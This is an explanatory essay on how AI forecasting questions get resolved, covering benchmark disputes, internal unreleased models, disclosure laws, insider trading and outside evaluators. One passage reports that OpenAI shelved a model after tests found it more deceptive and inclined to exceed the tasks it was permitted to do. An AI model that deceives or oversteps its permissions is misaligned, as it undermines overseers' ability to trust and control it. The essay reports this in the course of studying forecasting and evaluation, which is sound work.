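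Independent scores can also be too low. Epoch AI found that services that host openly available models tend to have more faults, such as answers that stop halfway, with new models than with established ones. Year-end forecast questions often depend on the newest models, so these faults could affect them more than most other questions.

The number of attempts behind a score also affects whether it counts. AI Digest accepts the best of many attempts on RE-Bench, because the human experts could also see their scores as they worked, but not on SWE-bench Verified (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). OpenAI's 71.7% for o3 was the best of five attempts, so it didn't count, and the best eligible score in December 2024 was 62%. A no-change forecast from 62% would have missed the final score by 18.9 points instead of 9.2. The respondents' median, which had looked only narrowly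 better than no change, therefore beat it easily.

A company's announcement can also shift forecasts sharply before anyone else has tested the model, as happened when OpenAI reported 25% for o3 on FrontierMath. In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the version OpenAI had released and got about 10%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* called the discrepancy a reason to scrutinise benchmarks closely. OpenAI may have scored higher because it used better tools, more computing or a different set of problems.

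By then the 2025 survey had closed. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast for FrontierMath was about 30 points below the eventual result of 40.7% before the o3 announcement and about 10 points above it afterward. The combined median of 40% was close to the result because it fell between these two medians, one too low and the other too high.

### What the gaps did to resolved questions

#### RE-Bench

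The RE-Bench question resolved at 1.13, Gemini 3 Pro's average score on five of the seven tasks, so the median forecast of 1.1 was off by 0.03. If the model had averaged 0.6 on the other two tasks, its score on all seven would have been 0.98 and the forecast would have been off by 0.12. If it had averaged 1.5, its score would have been 1.24 and the forecast would have been off by 0.14.

A trader in the matching Manifold market had written that agents scoring above 0.8 almost certainly existed but that perhaps nobody would test them.

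#### OSWorld

The OSWorld question had problems because the benchmark changed while forecasts were open. A major update in July 2025 altered most of its tasks, and about a tenth of the tasks rely on live data from the web. Traders in Manifold's *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* compared the original with the new version, OSWorld-Verified. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 26% to 28% on the original and almost 36% on the new one. OpenAI's computer-using agent dropped from as much as 36% to about 31%, and nobody could reliably convert one version's scores into the other's.

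Lifland first said he would either settle the question on the original benchmark, using an estimate if necessary, or cancel it. Traders later concluded that scores on the new version counted. One leading system made ten attempts and chose among them. A trader argued that the rules allowed this because the system never saw the true grades.

When AI Digest corrected the result from 66.3% to 72.6%, the market's winning range changed from 60–70% to 70–80%. Traders' last prices had put 7% on the first range and 83% on the second. The correction also moved the best AI system from below the students' score of 72.4% to just above it, but the students were tested on the original tasks and the AI system on a different version, so comparing the scores doesn't establish that AI had overtaken the students.

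#### Cybench and the scores companies were expected to hide

Many respondents to the 2025 survey had expected companies to hide high Cybench scores, but the highest published score was 82%. Companies may still have kept higher scores private, so AI systems were able to score at least 82%.

The respondents were partly right about disclosure. By May 2025 OpenAI had published results on its own collection of professional hacking challenges, where its Deep Research system scored 70%. Those results couldn't settle the question, and nobody had published a Cybench score for o3.

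The organisers had also missed a public result when they told respondents that the record was 35%. The US AI Safety Institute, a government body, had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median respondent expected a rise of 27 points. The same rise from 45% would have given a forecast of 72%, cutting the error from 20 points to 10.

#### Risk levels

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework and changed how it tracked biological and chemical risks. Binksmith and colleagues wrote in May that they would therefore leave two of the four risk questions unresolved. They later resolved the biological and chemical question as "yes", leaving only the persuasion question unresolved.

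That "yes" raised the median forecasts' average Brier score from 0.14 to 0.26. The median respondent also gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise the persuasion level, but OpenAI removed that category. Had OpenAI kept it, the average over all four questions would have been 0.28 if it had raised the level and 0.23 if it hadn't. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so without the persuasion answer there is no way to tell whether the forecasters did better than that.

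#### Errors in FrontierMath

A record can also be wrong because the test contains errors. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released a second version a month later. The change log in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

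The 2025 question had resolved at 40.7% on the flawed version of the main set. Epoch AI corrected or removed 128 of that set's 300 problems. In the extreme case where no model could get credit on any of those 128, a score of 40.7% would mean solving about 71% of the sound problems. The survey's median was right about the published score but may have been far below the share of sound problems that models could solve.

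Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the corrected version raised scores across the board but left the ranking of models much the same. The errors therefore mattered little for questions about which company leads, but a lot for questions about the level of the score. A set of 2026 questions on Manifold refers to the top score on Epoch AI's leaderboard, which was 18.8% for the hardest problems in December 2025. In June, Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 88% on the corrected version of those problems. Part of that rise came from the corrections, which a forecaster in December couldn't have extrapolated from past scores.

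#### Training compute

Companies rarely disclose how much computing they use to train a model, so outsiders infer it from release dates, prices, data centres and press reports. The AI Futures Project could therefore only guess at the largest training runs when it graded its scenario. One 2026 question on Manifold avoids this problem because it resolves on whether Epoch AI *will estimate* that a training run has exceeded 5 × 10²⁷ operations. That makes the question easier to settle but changes what people forecast. A forecaster who thinks such a run has a 60% chance of happening, and that Epoch AI would have a 50% chance of detecting it by the deadline, should answer about 30%.

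### The closure of Papers with Code

Forecasters need old records as well as new ones. The history of LAMBADA scores, for example, might have warned Steinhardt's contestants. For years the obvious place to find old records was Papers with Code, a free website that linked research papers to their code and ranked the results on each benchmark. Meta, which owned the site, closed it in July 2025. According to Codesota's *Papers with Code, retired* (2026), the web address now leads to a list of trending papers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and the leaderboards are gone. Codesota wants to be the site's successor, so it has an interest in stressing the loss.

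According to Coursera, the data remain publicly available, and researchers still use them. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) turns 1,918 of the site's language-processing leaderboards into a forecasting test. A model reads descriptions of two methods and predicts which one scored higher on a given benchmark. A small model trained for this task was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5.

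Their work also shows that the record was already patchy before the site closed. They skipped 327 of the leaderboards, about one in six, because they couldn't find a usable description of what the benchmark tested. Many entries also linked to a paper that only reported a result, so the team had to find and download another 908 papers that introduced the methods.

The archive still allows backtests on older benchmarks, but it no longer grows. A forecaster who wants the record on a lesser-known test after July 2025 has to search individual papers, and two forecasters who search separately may find different records. If a question's source is a leaderboard that has closed, someone must choose a replacement source after the forecasts are in.

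### Cooperation with companies

Record-keepers depend on AI companies for models, computing and sometimes money. Early access to models is the least controversial form of help. Epoch AI and METR both tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before its release, according to notes on Anthropic's model documentation titled *Epoch AI*. Testing before release can make an independent score available by launch day, which matters when a forecasting question is about to resolve. But the company decides which evaluators get access and when.

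According to the same notes, Anthropic has its own internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which relies on hundreds of mostly private benchmarks, and the internal scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. A forecasting question about "the highest index score" should therefore name Epoch AI as the publisher.

Donated computing can create a conflict of interest too. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, paid for Epoch AI's experiments on how hosting services affect scores. Epoch AI says it kept full editorial control, and it reported faults that appeared when it reached models through OpenRouter.

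In a forecasting tournament for bots, free credits from an AI company could distort the results even if the company never interfered. Suppose the credits attract 30 entrants to the company's models while only five use a rival's, and all 35 bots are equally skilled. There would then be an 86% chance that the winning bot used the company's models. Organisers can avoid this by comparing average scores instead of winners, or by running every model in the same bot.

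#### OpenAI and FrontierMath

The most serious dispute concerned FrontierMath. In November 2024 Epoch AI presented it as a test of unpublished problems, so that models could not learn the answers in training. A month later OpenAI used it to promote o3. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the test, and Fortune (2025) called the episode "a bit of a benchmarking scandal".

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had the solutions to all except a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still preparing. Epoch AI needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract let Epoch AI tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying, but many of them didn't know.

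Critics complained that some mathematicians might have refused to help if they had known who would own their work. They also objected that a company with the answers could train on them, or use them to choose the best version of a model, while its rivals could not. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and critics wanted that agreement in writing.

Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open, but said that it was free to test any company's models and publish the results, and that the 50 held-out problems would provide a check. But if a model scores about 25%, the margin of error on 50 problems is roughly 12 points either way, so an unfair advantage of five or ten points would probably go unnoticed.

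The scores give little sign that OpenAI's models had memorised the answers. A model that had memorised them would probably also have done well in Epoch AI's own test, but the released o3 scored much lower there than OpenAI had reported. OpenAI could still have had subtler advantages, such as choosing a scaffold that happened to suit the problems. By June 2026 Anthropic had the top score without access to OpenAI's problems, so a high score didn't require access.

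Epoch AI has since acknowledged that OpenAI's exclusive access "diminished confidence" in the results of OpenAI's models. It promised to keep ownership of its future benchmarks and to give all AI companies equal access. It depends less on company money than the dispute might suggest, and lists a $22.7 million grant in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, the foundation that commissioned the Metaculus AI tournament when it was called Open Philanthropy.

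### Duties to publish

A company's policy is an unreliable basis for a forecast question, because the company can change it before the deadline, as OpenAI did with persuasion. A law is harder to change. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. It requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of using more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model, and the Commission must publish a list of the models it considers a systemic risk.

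If the Commission keeps that list up to date, it could settle a question such as "How many companies will have a model above the threshold by December?", but not Manifold's question about a run 500 times larger. The Act requires companies to record how much computing they used, but they give that figure to regulators on request and don't have to publish it.

Companies that sign the Act's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, agree to send regulators a report on each model's most serious risks, and to publish a summary where that is needed to assess or reduce those risks. The summaries could help resolve questions about whether a company believes its model could help someone make a biological weapon. Companies would still define their own risk levels, so a question writer should describe the ability in plain words rather than rely on a label such as "high".

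Neither the Act nor the code requires a company to publish its score on a particular public benchmark, so resolving questions about SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld or Cybench will still depend on what companies choose to announce and what independent testers can afford to run. Organisers can reduce this problem by naming the tester, the benchmark version and a fallback source before they collect forecasts.

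## Forecasts about systems that have not been released

A forecast about "the best AI system" may cover every system in existence, but outsiders can usually check it only against released systems. Naming a tester, a benchmark version and a fallback source settles which published score will count, but it doesn't help when the strongest system has no published score because its developer has kept it in-house.

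Someone who predicts that AI will be able to do a task by June could mean that a company will have a system that can do it, that a company will announce one, or that the public will be able to use one. These events can be months apart, and the last may never happen.

### One system, three dates

OpenAI finished the main training run of GPT-4 about seven months before it released the model in March 2023, according to Buck's post *How useful is the information you get* on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research. The run therefore ended in about August 2022, the same month Hypermind closed its forecasts of the MMLU record that GPT-4 went on to set.

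The table gives the dates for GPT-4 and three systems from 2026.

| System | Existed inside the company | Company disclosed results | Outsiders could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About August 2022 | March 2023 | March 2023 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | By 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | Selected partners from April 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | By early August 2026 | 7 August 2026 (security tests) | Selected organisations first, in September 2026 |
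| GPT-6.1 Astra | By late September 2026 | 28 September 2026 (safety failings) | OpenAI cancelled the release |

The Mythos dates come from *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic gave the model to a small group of cybersecurity partners and did not plan a general release, but it published scores. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* lists 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, against 80.8% for Anthropic's best public model. That spring, a forecasting organiser would have recorded 93.9% if any published score counted, but about 81% if only public models did.

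The delay also affected LEAP's time-horizon forecasts for 2026. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for eight weeks when that survey opened, but METR published the model's horizon only three days before it closed. Most panelists were probably extrapolating from a record horizon when an existing system could already reach twice that length.

A company can announce a model's capabilities in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that on 7 August OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased model had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its risk framework. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI had formally put the model at that level by 3 September. If forecasters had been asked whether any OpenAI model would reach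 the critical level by mid-August, the question's organisers would have had to decide whether "cannot rule out" counted as a yes.

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it because in tests it was more deceptive than its predecessor and inclined to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which it does not name. Neither article gives a benchmark score, so they can't settle a question about record scores, even if this was OpenAI's strongest model.

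Organisers also need to define what counts as a release. GPT-6 Astra went first to selected organisations, with paying customers to follow "in the coming days". Availability can vary by country and can end. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found no public model that companies delayed or withheld in either place in the first five months of 2026, but it found several models that they offered only to approved users. It also reports that US export controls led Anthropic to pull its widely available Fable model and the restricted version of Mythos.

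It can be just as hard to say when a capability exists. A company's staff may run a public model with fewer safety filters or much more computing than customers get. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's loose estimate that companies use "like 10,000x" more computing. A company can therefore have capabilities well beyond those its customers have, even if it has released every model.

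### How large the lead might be

Start from METR's November figures, a 50% horizon of 27 hours for the best public models and one doubling every 3.6 months. Assume that one company's best internal model is 3.6 months ahead of the best public one. This lead is an assumption chosen to make the arithmetic easy, not a measurement. The internal model's horizon would then be 54 hours, by the formula

internal horizon = public horizon × 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

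The company's figure for November was 54 hours and the public record's was 27, so a forecast that exactly matched one would be wrong by a factor of two on the other.

The next table varies the assumed lead. It also uses the slower rate implied by METR's published records over the past year, one doubling every 4.8 months.

| Assumed lead | Internal horizon, doubling every 3.6 months | Internal horizon, doubling every 4.8 months |
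|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 33 hours | 31 hours |
| 2.5 months | 44 hours | 39 hours |
| 3.6 months | 54 hours | 45 hours |
| 6 months | 86 hours | 64 hours |

The 2.5-month row uses Buck's median guess at how far ahead company insiders are. Buck asked how far into the future a crystal ball would have to see to be as useful as a job at a leading AI company, and the company staff Buck consulted gave a similar median. But the guess covers everything insiders know that matters for safety, including training methods and how colleagues behave under pressure. Buck thinks staff no longer learn about new capabilities much sooner than outsiders, because competition pushes companies to release models quickly.

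Other evidence suggested that the lead had shrunk by early 2026. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's February grading, a reader estimated that consumers got the best coding agents only about a month after the companies did, and an AI 2027 co-author agreed. Delaney and colleagues estimated that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it. For GPT-5 they could confirm only three weeks of outside testing before release, although OpenAI may have had the model for longer.

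Evidence from later in the year suggests a larger lead, at least at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's November report described three unreleased models whose training had finished between July and October. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes all three as better than any public model. METR identified them only by codenames, so readers can't tell whether one was Claude Fable 5.2, which Epoch AI scored within a week of the report. The public would have waited about four months for Fable 5.2 if it was the first of the three to finish training, and at most about two months if it was the last.

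Anthropic had disclosed one of these models, "Model 2", in its August risk report. The blogger Zvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview. No published formula converts that eight-point gap into months or hours. Zvi suggests that Model 2 may be specialised for internal work, in which case its lead on research tasks could be much larger than its lead on a broad index. METR expects time horizons to differ very widely between kinds of work, so even a well-measured lead in software may not apply elsewhere.

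Epoch AI found that in 2026 the best downloadable models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. A company with a 3.6-month internal lead would be ahead of its own customers by about the same amount.

#### Why a changing lead matters more

A changing lead of internal models over public ones affects forecasts of growth rates, while a constant lead does not, because both horizons then double at the same speed. Suppose internal horizons double every 3.6 months and the lead grows from one month to five over a year. The public models then make eight months of progress in twelve, so their horizon doubles every 5.4 months. A forecaster could conclude that progress had slowed even though the internal rate had not changed. If the lead instead shrank from five months to one, the public horizon would double every 2.7 months.

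Several arguments suggest that the lead of unreleased systems over released ones will grow. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* argues that a company with an AI system that speeds up research has a strong incentive to keep it from competitors. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 interviewees clearly addressed the question. Ten expected companies to keep such models internal, and four expected public release. One of the others expected companies to train a large model, keep it, and sell cheaper models trained on its answers. Buck expects the lead to shrink while companies are closely matched, then grow if one of them pulls ahead. These are predictions about companies' behaviour, and the interview sample is small.

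METR's study of Anthropic shows that unreleased models can also change estimates of past progress. Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model put the recent rate of improvement at 1.7 times the earlier rate. METR's estimate was 1.9 because it included newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The 95% interval, from 1.5 to 2.8, contains both figures, so the extra models strengthened the case for acceleration but left its size uncertain.

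### Forecasters with inside knowledge

Some people learn results before the public does. One forecaster skipped the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score early, and readers then argued about whether insiders should bet. Some wanted them to because it would make the price more accurate, while others objected because insiders have obligations to whoever shared the secret. These are separate concerns, so both sides can be right.

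Another reason to want insiders to abstain when comparing forecasters is that an insider's good score isn't evidence of skill. How much an insider improves the group's forecast depends on how the organisers combine the answers. Suppose 30 people forecast 60%, 61% and so on up to 89%, and an insider who knows the true score is 86.4% joins them. The median moves only from 74.5% to 75%. In a prediction market, the same person could keep buying until the price was close to the true score. One insider therefore can't explain why the tournament's experts did better than its superforecasters on MMLU, though a group of insiders could.

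People bet real money on Polymarket, so the incentive to use secrets is stronger there. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, has praised the site because it "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market", according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. OpenAI, however, dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, according to a 2026 Wired story quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades.

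#### Suspicious trades before launches

Unusual Whales, a financial data company, flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023, according to the same Wired story. Thirteen new accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its browser. In December 2025, a few accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th. It released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts together made more than $13,000, according to The Information.

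These patterns are suspicious but don't prove insider trading. Unusual Whales looked for new accounts, thin trading histories and large bets, and some honest traders fit that description. If 1,000 honest accounts had traded on these events and 6% of them looked like this, the method would have flagged 60 honest accounts. The browser bets are harder to explain by chance, because thirteen newcomers took the same side within two days, but a public rumour could have attracted them too. OpenAI's dismissal of an employee confirms that at least one employee misused confidential information, but not that this person owned any of the flagged accounts.

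The cases that Gizmodo describes did not involve AI launches. Israel indicted two people accused of using secret military information to place bets. Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, banned two users for alleged insider trading, one a video editor for the YouTube creator MrBeast and the other a former candidate for governor of California.

Leaks also make a market look more skilful than the forecasters it is compared with. Suppose the price of "OpenAI will launch this week" is 50% on Monday and insiders push it to 95% on Wednesday. If the launch happens, a forecaster who said 60% on Monday gets a Brier score of 0.16, while Monday's price gets 0.25 and Wednesday's gets 0.0025. The forecaster beat the market when both had only public information, so a fair comparison uses Monday's price. The browser accounts appeared within 40 hours of the launch, so a price from a week earlier would have excluded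 their bets, but not any earlier leaks.

### Ways to settle the forecasts

#### Counting only released systems

Anybody can check the answer to a question about publicly available systems, provided the question specifies which customers, in which country, must have access. But such questions can't reveal which unreleased systems companies have, and the forecasts combine the chance that a system exists with the chance that the company will release it. In mid-September 2026, for example, a forecaster might have put 90% on OpenAI having trained a successor to GPT-6 Astra, and 90% on OpenAI releasing it by the end of October if it existed, which implies an 81% chance of a release by then.

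OpenAI had the successor but cancelled its release, so the combined forecast gets a Brier score of 0.66. Scored separately, the forecast that the model existed gets 0.01 and the forecast that OpenAI would release it gets 0.81. Separate scores would show that the forecaster understood the technology but misjudged the company's decision. However, the forecast that the model existed can be scored only if the company admits that it exists, as OpenAI did here.

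#### Scoring again after disclosure

A question can also resolve twice, first on the public record at the deadline and again a fixed time later, when companies may have disclosed more. Suppose two forecasters predicted the best SWE-bench Verified score of any system in existence on 31 March 2026, one at 84% and the other at 90%. Public models had reached roughly 81% by then, so the forecasters' errors would be about 3 and 9 points. A week later Anthropic disclosed a score of 93.9%, which would change the errors to about 10 and 4 points and reverse the ranking.

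The second result still needs care. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview in February, and the score published in April may belong to a later version. Companies also choose what to disclose and may take years to do so. METR's November 2026 report mentions an Anthropic model from 2022 that the company had never released. A question can't stay open indefinitely, so some systems will still be undisclosed at its second date.

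Regular reporting would help. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that developers report internal models' scores on benchmarks such as RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified, after every major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. They chose these two partly because forecasters use them, but they warn that the strongest models may be nearing the top of both. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow 1.8-fold in 90 days, so a company's models could be well ahead of its last report even if it followed the rule.

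California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, already requires developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The law does not specify which capabilities they must report, so a compliant summary might not settle any question about a benchmark. Charnock and colleagues accept that some details, such as how a company divides its computing power, could help rivals, and suggest giving those to regulators or auditors in confidence. An auditor could then settle a forecast that the public couldn't check.

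#### Sealed forecasts by company staff

Employees could record forecasts now and reveal them later. An employee would write the forecast in a file and publish a fingerprint, a short code computed from the file's exact contents. After the employee releases the file, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the file has not changed. The file should include some random text, because outsiders could otherwise work out the forecast early by computing the codes for every likely number and finding the match.

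Sealed forecasts would show what staff believed on a given date. If staff also forecast rival companies' models, the results could separate private information from forecasting skill. Buck points out that employees have to wait for news of other companies like everyone else. If staff beat outsiders easily on their own company's models but not on rivals', their advantage comes mostly from private information.

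Organisers would need a complete register of the sealed files, because otherwise an employee could seal ten different forecasts and reveal only the best. Staff can also influence the outcome, for example by helping to choose a launch date they have forecast. A sealed forecast of an internal score is of little use until the score is published. Companies may already have suitable forecasts. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating*, the data that Anthropic gave METR included forecasts of a future model's results. Anthropic could seal such forecasts and release them once the model is public.

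#### Access for outside evaluators

Evaluators who work inside a company can examine models that the public can't. METR spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's data and found faster progress than its own team had expected. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's best estimate of the overall acceleration was about 2, with 1.3 at the low end of its plausible range. The two figures may not measure exactly the same thing, but the comparison suggests that well-informed outsiders were missing something important.

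Evaluators given access by a company can still disagree with it. In May 2026, METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR had seen non-public material, and in its original review it judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that conclusion.

Readers still have to trust the evaluator. Anthropic could redact anything in METR's November report, which originally ran to about 100 pages. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions because the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Other arrangements are even less visible, and miclchen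 notes in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* that for many models the public record doesn't show how long outside evaluators had before release.

To resolve a forecast question, a company could let the evaluator publish only a yes or no and keep the evidence private. Suppose the question is whether any company has a system with a 50% time horizon above 50 hours. An evaluator who measures 54 hours at one company can answer yes, but one who measures 40 hours would need access to every leading company to answer no, because a competitor may have a stronger system.
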